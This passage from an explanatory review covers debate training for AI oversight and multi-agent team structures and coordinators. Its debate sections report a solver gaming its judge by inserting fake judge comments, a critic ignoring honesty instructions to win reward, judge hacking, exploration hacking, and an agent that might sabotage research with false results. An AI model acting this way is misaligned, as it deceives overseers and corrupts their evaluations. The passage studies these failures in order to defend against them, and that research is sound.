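Some of the stability may come from slower training. In the debate runs, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value and used only about half of each batch to train the solver. A solver that changes more slowly should take longer to learn to exploit the judge. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so a baseline with equally small updates would help show how much the critic contributed.

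### A more accurate solver and a less honest critic

In the baseline, the solver learned to add comments written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its responses contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the solver did not learn to do this, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Part of debate's advantage may therefore come from preventing one crude trick that a simple filter might also catch.

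The critic learned to point out real gaps in the solver's reasoning, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. It often conceded that a solution was right early in training, but rarely did by the end. One version of its prompt included instructions to put the truth before winning and to confirm correct solutions, but the critic disregarded them because it received more reward for attacking every solution.

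In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic can still do its job. After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer, so the critic matters only for its effect on the solver. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This argument is reasonable if the aim is accurate solutions. But the solver and critic share weights, so training rewards the same model for sound answers as solver and for bluffing as critic. The experiment did not test whether the bluffing spreads to other tasks.

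The game also needed a limit on the length of critiques. Without one, the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept the two sides in balance. However, a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error, which is where a weaker judge needs help. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to end in judge hacking unless something restricts the players.

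Another test suggests that the method is limited by how little the judge responds to arguments. Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy, or that the judge may be too unlikely to change its verdict.

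### Weaker judges and longer debates

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline deteriorated fastest. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the solver reply slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched accuracy under the standard judge with a single critique.

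The solver's reply gave no advantage in preliminary runs with the standard judge, whose performance had not declined with a single critique. A longer debate may be worthwhile only when the judge can't work out the answer itself. The reply did not make the arguments more honest. The critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the solver answered with accusations and capital letters. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without the reply.

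Exploits also seem to transfer between problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on a fifth of the data, it learned less that carried over to new problems, and the drop was larger for training on true answers than for training on the judge's verdicts. They attribute this to the fact that a judge tends to make the same errors on every question, while each problem requires different mathematics. If so, a model could learn a trick from a few exploitable problems and use it on the rest.

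### Two studies that temper the result

Another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, used a similar design but found more judge hacking. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

These two findings are compatible. The solver learns from the difference in reward between its better and worse attempts, so it can still learn from a harsh judge. If a misled judge accepts 40% of correct solutions and 15% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn more reward on average. But if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts only 2% of both correct and wrong solutions, the solver has almost nothing to learn from. That may be why accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs without word limits.

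Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two studies mainly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, which could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions correctly. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells's team to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton's team at DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, which left the models more to learn in both roles. These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in too many ways to show which one matters.

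Gould and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, used best-of-N selection to study debate training with less compute. This method generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Like training, it favors high-scoring responses, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. A weaker judge estimated the probability that each solution was right after reading each critique. Suppose the judge gives solution X a probability of 0.9 after a typical critique and 0.3 after the most damaging one, while solution Y gets 0.7 and 0.6. X ranks higher if solutions are scored after a typical critique, but Y ranks higher if they are scored after the most damaging one. A single random draw has a 2% chance of picking the judge's favourite among the 50 solutions, and choosing the best of ten draws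 raises that to 18%.

The experiments covered 28 questions from programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's verdict alone made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. A rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs. Giving the solver as many extra thinking tokens as the debate used worked less well than debate on programming and puzzles, but better on proofs.

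Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference to accuracy. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind study, in which preliminary runs with a frozen critic did about as well as the baseline or worse. One possible reason is that best-of-N treats each question separately. It can select a misleading solution, but the solver doesn't learn a trick it can reuse on every later question. A fixed critic may cope with misleading solutions selected one at a time but fail against a solver that learns such tricks.

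Arcadia Alignment calls its result on critic optimisation inconclusive. Stronger selection relies on fewer critiques, which makes small improvements harder to detect. The debaters also could not reason privately, so a critic often listed several false errors before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust it.

### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a sealed data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The operators then reset the data centre.

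The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so the DeepMind results bear on it directly. It depends on four claims.

| Claim | Support from the DeepMind study | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game almost as well as possible | Results against earlier and later opponents became fairly stable | Whether the players avoided better strategies |
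| An agent that plays this well makes few errors | Accuracy rose and stayed near its peak | How few, and whether this holds for research |
| Further training keeps errors rare while the agent is in use | The judge's performance held up over many updates | New kinds of task |
| The remaining errors can't add up to serious harm | None | The whole claim |

The main threat to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For instance, a critic might never raise a certain objection, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues say that no one yet knows how to rule this out reliably. Stable results are weak evidence that the models are playing their best, since two players can settle on weaker strategies.

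The DeepMind team came closest to testing this when they prompted the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the prompt, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. Accuracy also recovered without a critic under the standard judge, so the reward caused the recovery rather than debate. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, and a harder one would use a model that had learned to hide its abilities.

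For the second claim, a developer would need an upper limit on the agent's error rate. The DeepMind solver still got about a quarter of the problems wrong at its peak. Much of that was probably due to lack of skill, since training on true answers left 23% wrong. The theory also requires splitting arguments into smaller claims, which the DeepMind game doesn't do, so its results provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with the prover-estimator protocol. They found that its theoretical assumptions did not hold in practice, even though they had designed the rewards to match the theory.

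The third claim gets the most useful support. In the sketch, the agent keeps training while in use, so any exploit it discovered would keep earning rewards. The DeepMind baseline would be a poor choice for such a system because it got worse with more training. Debate's long plateau is encouraging, but the tasks stayed the same throughout.

The fourth claim depends on where and how people use the agent. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions between updates and about ten of them (1%) are harmful. The argument works if serious harm would require many more than ten harmful actions, but fails if one is enough.

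### Errors that a judge keeps making

Random errors by the judge mostly cancel out over a long training run. If each vote has a 20% chance of being wrong, right solutions still earn an average of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2. Systematic errors don't cancel out, so a judge that always believes a certain kind of false argument will teach the debaters to use it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can produce such errors. Human judges are therefore not automatically a safe replacement for the model judge in the DeepMind study.

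Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a partial remedy. The method assumes that people get at most a small fraction of questions wrong, but that no one knows which ones. The debater attacking a claim may replace the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. In theory, with unlimited computing power on both sides, the defender wins only if its argument would still hold with that many errors.

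Deciding which questions to count is difficult. A judge may be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but if the debaters steer half their final questions into that 1%, the judge will be wrong at least half the time. In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε without true answers for comparison. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes provide better answers. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until it starts to prevent useful work and then lower it a little, which bases the limit on practicality rather than safety.

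Several judges may do better than one if they have different weaknesses. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer a judge towards its blind spots, and that juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated. Juries do worse than a single judge when the jurors share a bias, because a vote among jurors who are usually wrong is wrong even more often than each juror alone.

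The evidence from Carro and colleagues fits this warning. In panels of similar model judges, correct minorities abandoned their answer more often than incorrect ones fixed theirs, even when the correct minority had been more confident. In diverse panels, the reverse happened. None of the training experiments described here used a jury, so no one knows whether debaters would learn to exploit any biases its members still shared.

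### Tasks without an answer key

The DeepMind team chose maths because they could check the answers, but debate training would be most valuable for work whose answers people can't check, such as open-ended research. A poor choice of research question is harder to refute than a false step in a calculation, and a persuasive defence of it may closely resemble a sound one. Buhl and colleagues also note that researchers often rely on judgement built up from many examples, which they may be unable to explain as a chain of arguments.

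Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing such tasks with small models and a small judge, then replacing the answer key with a much stronger judge that isn't used in training. This would reveal exploits that work only on the small judge, but not those that work on both.

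## Is one fixed set of roles good for every task?

No single set of roles is good for every task. In one large experiment, the same team structure raised the success rate from 35% to 63% on financial research and cut it from 57% to 28% on a planning game. Most of the evidence comes from teams that divide the work, although some of those teams also debate.

A role is an agent's job in a team, such as planner, programmer or tester. Roles are fixed if people set them before seeing the task. The team's structure includes these roles, who reads whose output, and the order in which the agents act.

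### Teams modelled on companies

The best-known teams with fixed roles, ChatDev and MetaGPT, date from 2023 and write software by imitating a software company. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) reports that ChatDev passes work through a fixed series of stages, while MetaGPT turns standard operating procedures into rules for how agents communicate. In such a team, one agent might write the requirements, a second the design, a third the code and a fourth the tests.

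Such a team is predictable because the same stages run in the same order every time. It is also easy to inspect. If the finished program lacks a feature, a person can check whether the requirements left it out or the programmer overlooked it. Because each agent has its own context, the tester doesn't read the programmer's abandoned attempts. This saves tokens and may make the tester less likely to repeat the programmer's assumptions.

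The main objection to fixed roles is that the designer must choose the team before seeing the task. A team built to write whole programs would send a one-line correction through all four stages, and it would have no security specialist when a task needed one. Dochkina adds that people keep to fixed roles partly because retraining is slow, whereas a language model can switch jobs at once. Gu, Wang and colleagues similarly object that agents in a debate usually repeat the same kind of contribution for a set number of rounds.

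### Five structures and six kinds of work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how much the choice of structure matters. The latest version of the study covers 260 configurations, each combining one of nine models, one structure and one of six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest is GPT-5. The tasks require an agent to use tools over several steps, unlike the exam questions in most debate studies.

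The five structures were:

- **Single agent:** one model does the whole task.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator divides the task among three agents, checks their work and can give them more to do, for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate as equals for three rounds, using tools as they go.
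- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also send one another messages.

The table compares each team's average success rate with the single agent's. The changes are relative, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. A dash means the paper's text does not give the figure.

| Benchmark | Single agent (% solved) | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
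| Financial research (Finance Agent) | 34.9 | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8 | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | – |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9 | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2 | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4 | +1.7% | −19.2% | – | – |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8 | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |

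Kim and colleagues attribute the two extremes to whether the work divides into separate parts. In financial research, one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent crafts a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. The centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, since looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory.

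This explanation is plausible, but Kim and colleagues arrived at it by reading transcripts after they had the results. They also scored each benchmark for complexity, and the two extremes had almost equal scores, 0.407 for financial research and 0.419 for crafting. A designer with a new kind of task would therefore still have to judge how well the task can be divided.

The smaller differences are unreliable because the software and command-line benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, and the others used 50 or 100. The independent team is also a weak test of working separately. It doesn't take a vote, so its poor results are weak evidence against the majority voting that matched or beat debate in earlier experiments.

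### Overhead and errors

Teams need extra turns to divide work and exchange findings. Kim and colleagues define coordination overhead as the percentage increase in turns over a single agent. The hybrid team took 44.3 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for the single agent, an overhead of 515%.

| Structure | Turns per task | Overhead | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 |
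| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

According to the paper, every structure used the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. That would leave the single agent 667 tokens per turn and the hybrid team only 108, which could explain why teams did poorly when each step needed careful reasoning.

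However, the budgets may not have been equal. Judging from the paper's figures for success per token, the teams used between 1.3 and 4.8 times as many tokens as the single agent. The settings allowed the single agent at most ten steps, while the three agents in the centralised team could take up to 45 between them. Some of the gain on financial research may therefore come from extra computation.

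The last column of the table estimates, from the tokens in the transcripts, the extra work caused by coordination failures. The independent team's value of 17.2 does not mean that it made 17 times as many mistakes as the single agent. Based on the reported success rates, the independent team failed on 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's 53.4%.

Some errors were less common when agents checked one another's work. Agents lost track of facts established earlier at a rate of 24.1% in the independent team, 11.2% in the decentralised team and 8.3% in the centralised one. The hybrid team had more coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what, at a rate of 12.4% compared with 1.8% for the centralised team. But error amplification did not help to predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other factors (p = 0.66).

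### How well can anyone predict the best structure?

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts the success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. It explains about 37% of the variation among configurations left out of the fitting. A version with only ability and the numbers of tools and agents explains 36%, so the measures of coordination add very little.

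The equation is better at ranking structures than at predicting scores. It picked the best structure for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a version based only on the model's ability. However, these configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. If eight models do best on financial research with an orchestrator, a ninth probably will too.

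The equation's predictions were inaccurate for newer models. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on web research. The equation predicted that the hybrid team would be the best structure for all three, with 56% success. The hybrid team scored between 39% and 44% and was not the best structure for any of them. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure partly to applying the equation to models more capable than those used to fit it.

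They also suggest a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. The table has exceptions above and below that level. The decentralised team gained on office tasks, where a single agent already solved 62.9%, and the centralised team lost on command-line tasks, where a single agent solved 34.4%.

The statistical support for this rule is also weaker than the paper claims. The paper calls it the most robust finding and cites p = 0.004, but that value is for a term showing that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams too. The term that tests whether adding agents helps less on such tasks has p = 0.105 when the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks.

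The benefit of a team also depends on the model. The three newer models score the same on a general index of ability, but the best team raised GPT-5.2 only from 45% to 48%, while it raised Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%.

Which model gets which job may also matter. In centralised teams that paired a strong and a weak model from the same developer, success on web research was two to five points higher when the weak model orchestrated and the strong one searched than with the roles reversed. Anthropic's research system instead uses its stronger model as the orchestrator. The differences are too small to show that Anthropic's choice is wrong, but they cast doubt on the idea that the orchestrator always needs the best model.

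### Agents that choose their own roles

A designer could let the agents work out their roles during the task instead of choosing among fixed teams. In an experiment with eight models and up to 256 agents, Dochkina compared ways for agents to work out their roles. The abstract reports 25,000 tasks, but the paper's breakdown adds up to 20,810.

In the most successful method, called Sequential, the agents act in a fixed order. Each one reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses a role or decides to contribute nothing. In the centralised method, a coordinator assigns all the roles and the agents work in parallel. In the third method, the agents announce their intentions before choosing roles. The fourth gives them full autonomy, and they choose all at once, with information only about which roles they took in past tasks.

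A judge model scored each solution from 1 to 4 on each of accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The final score is the total divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1.

| How agents get their roles | 8 agents, GPT-4.1 mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| In turn, after reading finished work | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| From a coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| After announcing intentions | 0.510 | – |
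| All at once, with full autonomy | 0.503 | – |

Sequential beat the coordinator by 14% (1.7 points out of 16 on the judge's scale) with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and beat full autonomy by 44% (3.5 points) with GPT-4.1 mini. It also beat the coordinator by about 12% with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

These results don't show that choosing a role is better than being assigned one, because the methods also differ in another way. Under Sequential, agents can read the finished work of earlier agents, while the coordinator's agents work in parallel and can't. Dochkina attributes the advantage to seeing what earlier agents had done. A fairer test would add a team whose agents work in sequence but have assigned roles. If that team did as well as Sequential, the benefit would come from working in sequence rather than from choosing roles.

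The finding that weaker models need rigid structure is less well supported. In a separate test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when agents organised themselves and 0.574 with fixed roles. GLM-5 scored 0.519 when agents organised themselves and 0.574 with fixed roles. Dochkina concludes that self-organisation works only above some threshold of ability. But the only evidence for the reversal comes from GLM-5, and that model gained from choosing its own roles under Sequential, so the method of coordination may matter more than a general threshold.

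The scoring is another weakness. Dochkina acknowledges that model judges may prefer longer answers, and no humans checked the scores. The tasks were invented for the experiment, and many have no single correct answer. In a typical task, the agents plan a company's move to a stricter security system. A team whose members build on one another's work could make its plan longer and more coherent without making it better.

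The experiment also has no single-agent baseline, so it can't show whether any of these teams improved on one agent by enough to justify the extra tokens. Under Sequential, the second agent reads one earlier contribution and the last reads fifteen, so 16 agents read 120 in total. With DeepSeek v3.2, the reported efficiency figures imply about 47,000 tokens for Sequential and 28,000 for the coordinator. On simple tasks, increasing a self-organising team from 64 to 256 agents left quality about the same, and almost half of the 256 did nothing.

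Dochkina is the only author and plans to release the code and data once a journal or conference accepts the paper. Until other researchers repeat the experiment, the finding is best read as a promising result about working in sequence.

Agents may behave differently even without assigned roles. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, put several models in a group chat to plan a project, telling each only its name and the names of the others. Two judge models classified the messages by behaviour, such as taking the lead or agreeing. The average similarity between agents' behaviour was 0.56 for different models and 0.85 for copies of one model, where 1 means identical. Copies may therefore need assigned roles more than a mixed group does. But El Kandoussi did not measure the quality of the plans, and agents can talk differently without dividing the work sensibly.

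### Who speaks next

Even when every agent has the same job, their speaking order is part of the team structure. In most turn-based debates, an agent finishes its whole message before anyone can reply. If its first sentence contains an error, the others must read several more sentences based on it. In *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate*, Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues (2026) tested whether letting agents interrupt would limit the effect of such errors.

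Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 1,000 MMLU questions. In the interruptible version, the program reveals a speaker's message one sentence at a time. After each sentence, every listener writes a private plan, states which answer it supports and rates the urgency of speaking from 0 to 9. If any listeners choose to interrupt, the one with the highest rating takes over, and the program discards the rest of the original message. The debate ends after 500 tokens of public discussion, and a vote follows.

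The experimenters controlled the starting answers, so either one or two of the three agents began with a wrong answer.

| Speaking order | One agent starts wrong (%) | Two agents start wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 68.7 | 37.2 |
| Most urgent speaks next, no interruptions | 73.8 | 43.7 |
| Most urgent speaks next, interruptions allowed | 79.2 | 49.5 |

About half the improvement came from choosing the speaker by urgency and half from letting agents interrupt each other. Interruptions by agents with the right answer corrected a listener about twice as often as interruptions by agents with a wrong answer misled one. Late interruptions were riskier, and near the token limit, agents with a wrong answer became more persuasive when they interrupted than agents with the right answer.

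The fixed order was a weak baseline because an agent with a wrong answer always spoke first. *When Order Matters* (2026) studies this problem, which it calls "first-speaker bias". A random-order baseline would have shown how much of the gain came from not starting with a wrong answer.

The results also look different next to a vote. When only one agent started wrong, an immediate vote would have been right every time, so even the best debate lost about 21 points. When two started wrong, the vote would always have failed and debate rescued almost half the questions. If q is the share of split questions on which the majority starts right, debate with interruptions matches the vote when

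79.2q + 49.5(100% − q) = 100q,

which gives a q of about 70%. Below that, debate would do better than an immediate vote over the same three answers. With the fixed order, the break-even point is about 54%. Flexible turns would therefore make debate useful in more cases, at least for this model and these questions. But the 500-token limit doesn't count the private plans, so a larger vote with the same total computation might still win.

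The gain in this experiment came from rules about who could speak and when. Live Science's *Scientists made AI agents ruder* credits assigned personalities, but the debate prompt published in the paper contains none.

### A simple rule may be enough

The case for adapting the structure to the task is fairly strong. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a single agent had an average success rate of 45.5% across the six benchmarks, and the centralised team had 43.9%. Choosing the best reported structure for each benchmark would have raised the average to 51.4%.

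But most of that gain needs no training. A rule that used the centralised team for financial research and a single agent for everything else would have scored 50.2%. Both this score and the 51.4% rely on hindsight. Still, a designer could reasonably have guessed that separate agents can read company filings and news reports at the same time, while craft steps have to be done in order.

A small experiment on interruptions suggests the same thing. In *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026), one model described a word and another, Llama 3 8B, tried to guess it. Prompting the listener to decide when to interrupt lowered the success rate from 74.3% to 50.0%. Training it to interrupt kept the rate at 74.3% and reduced communication by 24%. But telling the speaker to be concise, with no interruptions, reduced communication by 20% and gave a 75.3% success rate.

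A trained coordinator could still be worth having. A rule for each kind of task ignores differences between tasks of that kind, and it is hard to write rules for what to ask each agent or when to stop. To justify the training, the coordinator would have to beat both one fixed team and a simple rule for choosing between a team and a single agent, on tasks it had not seen and with the same budget.

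## How is a model trained to coordinate a team?

The usual method is trial and error. A coordinator writes several plans for the same question, a program runs them, and training makes the plans that led to a right answer more likely. In their developers' tests, coordinators trained this way beat single models and hand-built teams, but few of those tests compared them with voting on an equal budget. In the best-documented case, though, most of the gain on new kinds of task came from choosing the right model for each job.

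### What a coordinator decides

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys 84 papers, systems and benchmarks up to May 2026 and divides coordination into five decisions. Suppose someone wants the latest revenue of forty companies. The coordinator has to decide when to start another agent instead of searching by itself. It chooses which agent should look up each company, perhaps a cheap model for famous companies and a stronger one for obscure ones. It decides what to tell each agent and which other agents' findings that agent may read. It also has to combine the results, even when two agents report different figures, and decide when to stop searching for the last few companies' revenue.

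Learning when to start an agent is hard because the coordinator only sees the result of the choice it made. If the agent finds a figure, nobody knows whether the coordinator would have found it alone. Zhang found work on the first four decisions but no method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. The systems Zhang surveyed stop after a fixed number of steps or when an outside check accepts the answer.

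Researchers had earlier automated the search for team structures. In 2024, GPTSwarm treated a team as a graph and optimised its links, while AFlow searched for whole workflows. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *COLLATOR* that such methods usually started from agents or building blocks that people had defined.

### The Conductor

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Japanese company Sakana AI, trained a coordinator called the Conductor, which puts most of these decisions into one written plan. ICLR 2026 accepted their paper, *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*. The Conductor is a 7-billion-parameter model built from Qwen2.5. It can call seven larger workers: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Qwen3-32B, counted twice, with thinking mode on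 and with it off.

The Conductor handles a question in four steps:

1. It reads the question and a numbered list of workers. The list hides the workers' names, so the Conductor has to learn from its rewards what "Model 0" or "Model 1" does well.
2. After some reasoning, it writes three lists with up to five entries each. They give the worker for each step, the instruction for that worker, and whether the worker sees all the earlier steps or none of them.
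3. A program sends the instructions to the workers in order, along with any earlier messages the plan allows.
4. The last worker's output becomes the answer.

In one example, the task is to write a program that counts certain stretches of a list of numbers. The Conductor tells Model 2 to develop an efficient method, then gives Model 0 access to Model 2's work and tells it to write the method in Python.

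During training, a program compares the final answer with an answer key. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer from a readable plan scores 0.5, and a plan the program can't read scores 0. The Conductor gets no separate reward for good instructions or a sensible choice of workers.

### Learning from the better attempts

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each attempt against other attempts at the same question. The result is called the attempt's advantage:

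advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the first attempt and lowers it for every token in the other three, within a limit on the size of each update. If all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

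The Conductor's scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 would produce the same advantages, because adding a constant to every score or rescaling them all doesn't change the formula's result. Giving a readable but wrong plan 0.5 matters only when some plans are unreadable. Scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training discourages the unreadable plan and neither encourages nor discourages the two wrong ones.

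Nielsen and colleagues used much larger groups, with 64 plans for each question and four questions per update. Over 200 updates, the Conductor wrote 51,200 plans for problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. Early plans gave sensible instructions but rarely included checks of the work. Later ones often included planning and verification. The number of steps also came to depend on the task, typically one or two for the exam questions in MMLU and three or four for the programming problems in LiveCodeBench. In the Conductor's best plans for LiveCodeBench, Gemini and Claude outlined a solution before GPT-5 wrote the code.

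These strategies came from the prompt as well as the reward. The prompt suggests refining an earlier solution and includes four example plans. When the experimenters removed the examples and trained the model again, accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 64.3% to 54.9%.

### How much better is the Conductor's team?

The next table compares the Conductor with the best single worker on each benchmark when every model could reason at full length. Training included problems similar to those in the first four rows.

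| Benchmark | Best single worker (%) | Conductor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 93.5 | 94.1 |
| General reasoning (RLPR) | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 90.8 | 93.3 |
| Programming with many function calls (BigCodeBench) | 37.5 | 37.9 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 84.8 | 87.5 |

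The Conductor has the highest score in every row, but several of the differences are tiny. It leads by about half a question out of 148 on BigCodeBench and by less than one question out of 30 on AIME, although the experimenters repeated the tests to reduce noise. The systems also use different amounts of compute, since the Conductor calls about three workers per question and the single models answer once.

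Nielsen and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison with other teams. They limited every worker to 4,096 tokens of output and set its private reasoning to the minimum. The table gives averages over the first four benchmarks above. Mixture-of-agents is a hand-built team. MASRouter learns to choose among structures and roles that people designed, and RouterDC learns to send each question to one model.

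| System | Worker calls | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question | Cost per question (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductor | about 3 | 72.4 | 1,820 | 2.4 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 8 | 62.1 | 11,203 | 4.9 |
| MASRouter | 4–5 | 56.9 | 4,970 | 1.3 |
| RouterDC | 1 | 52.4 | 840 | 0.6 |

The Conductor was ten points more accurate than mixture-of-agents and used less than a fifth of the tokens. But mixture-of-agents chose one of the seven workers at random to write its final answer, so the writer was often a weak model. Nielsen and colleagues claim that every rival except RouterDC costs more to run than the Conductor, but by their own figures MASRouter costs little more than half as much, presumably because the Conductor calls more expensive models.

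Restricting the workers' reasoning also made coordination look more valuable. On these four benchmarks, the Conductor led the best single worker by 8.2 points when the workers could barely reason in private, but by only 1.1 points when they could reason at full length. Having one model reason and another answer helps most when neither can reason much by itself.

The only comparison with voting covers MMLU. Five votes from a single model scored between 91.0% and 91.6%, depending on the model, and used about 1,400 to 1,700 tokens. The Conductor scored 93.1% with 735 tokens and also cost less. This is good evidence for coordination on one benchmark. However, a vote that mixed the three strongest workers would have been a harder test, because mixed votes did well against mixed debates.

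On the three benchmarks unlike the training problems, GPT-5 alone averaged 68.6%. The average rose to 69.8% when the Conductor planned as usual but every worker was GPT-5, and to 72.9% with the full set of workers. Planning by itself added about one point, and access to different models added about three more.

Nielsen and colleagues also replaced the Conductor with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not been trained to coordinate, and gave it the three strongest workers. It averaged 72.0% on the same three benchmarks, less than one point below the Conductor. On LiveCodeBench, it scored much lower than the Conductor, 70.3% against 83.9%. The Conductor had trained on similar programming problems, while Gemini relied too much on models that did badly at them. A strong model with a good prompt may coordinate almost as well as the Conductor on unfamiliar tasks, though the Conductor is small and should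 be cheaper to run.

After a short extra round of training, the Conductor could also read its team's answer and either accept it or write a new plan, which is close to training it to decide when to stop. Being able to revise the plan raised the number of correct answers by three on BigCodeBench and two on GPQA Diamond, and made no difference on AIME. It took fewer than twice as many calls.

Sakana AI had announced another coordinator, TRINITY, a few days before the Conductor. TRINITY's developers evolved this small coordinator by trying variations and keeping those that scored well. It assigns three fixed roles, whereas the Conductor writes a new instruction for every step. Part of the Conductor study suggests that this freedom matters more when problems have many detailed requirements. Nielsen and colleagues trained a version that chose the workers and what they could read, but gave every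 worker the same instruction to solve the question. Accuracy fell by less than one point on three benchmarks and by 5.7 points on LiveCodeBench, whose problems have many such requirements. According to Sakana AI's *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, a summary of the paper, the company's commercial system Fugu builds on both coordinators.

### Starting copies in parallel

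Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, learns to divide a task among copies of itself that work at the same time, whereas the Conductor's program runs one step after another. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how this "Agent Swarm" was trained.

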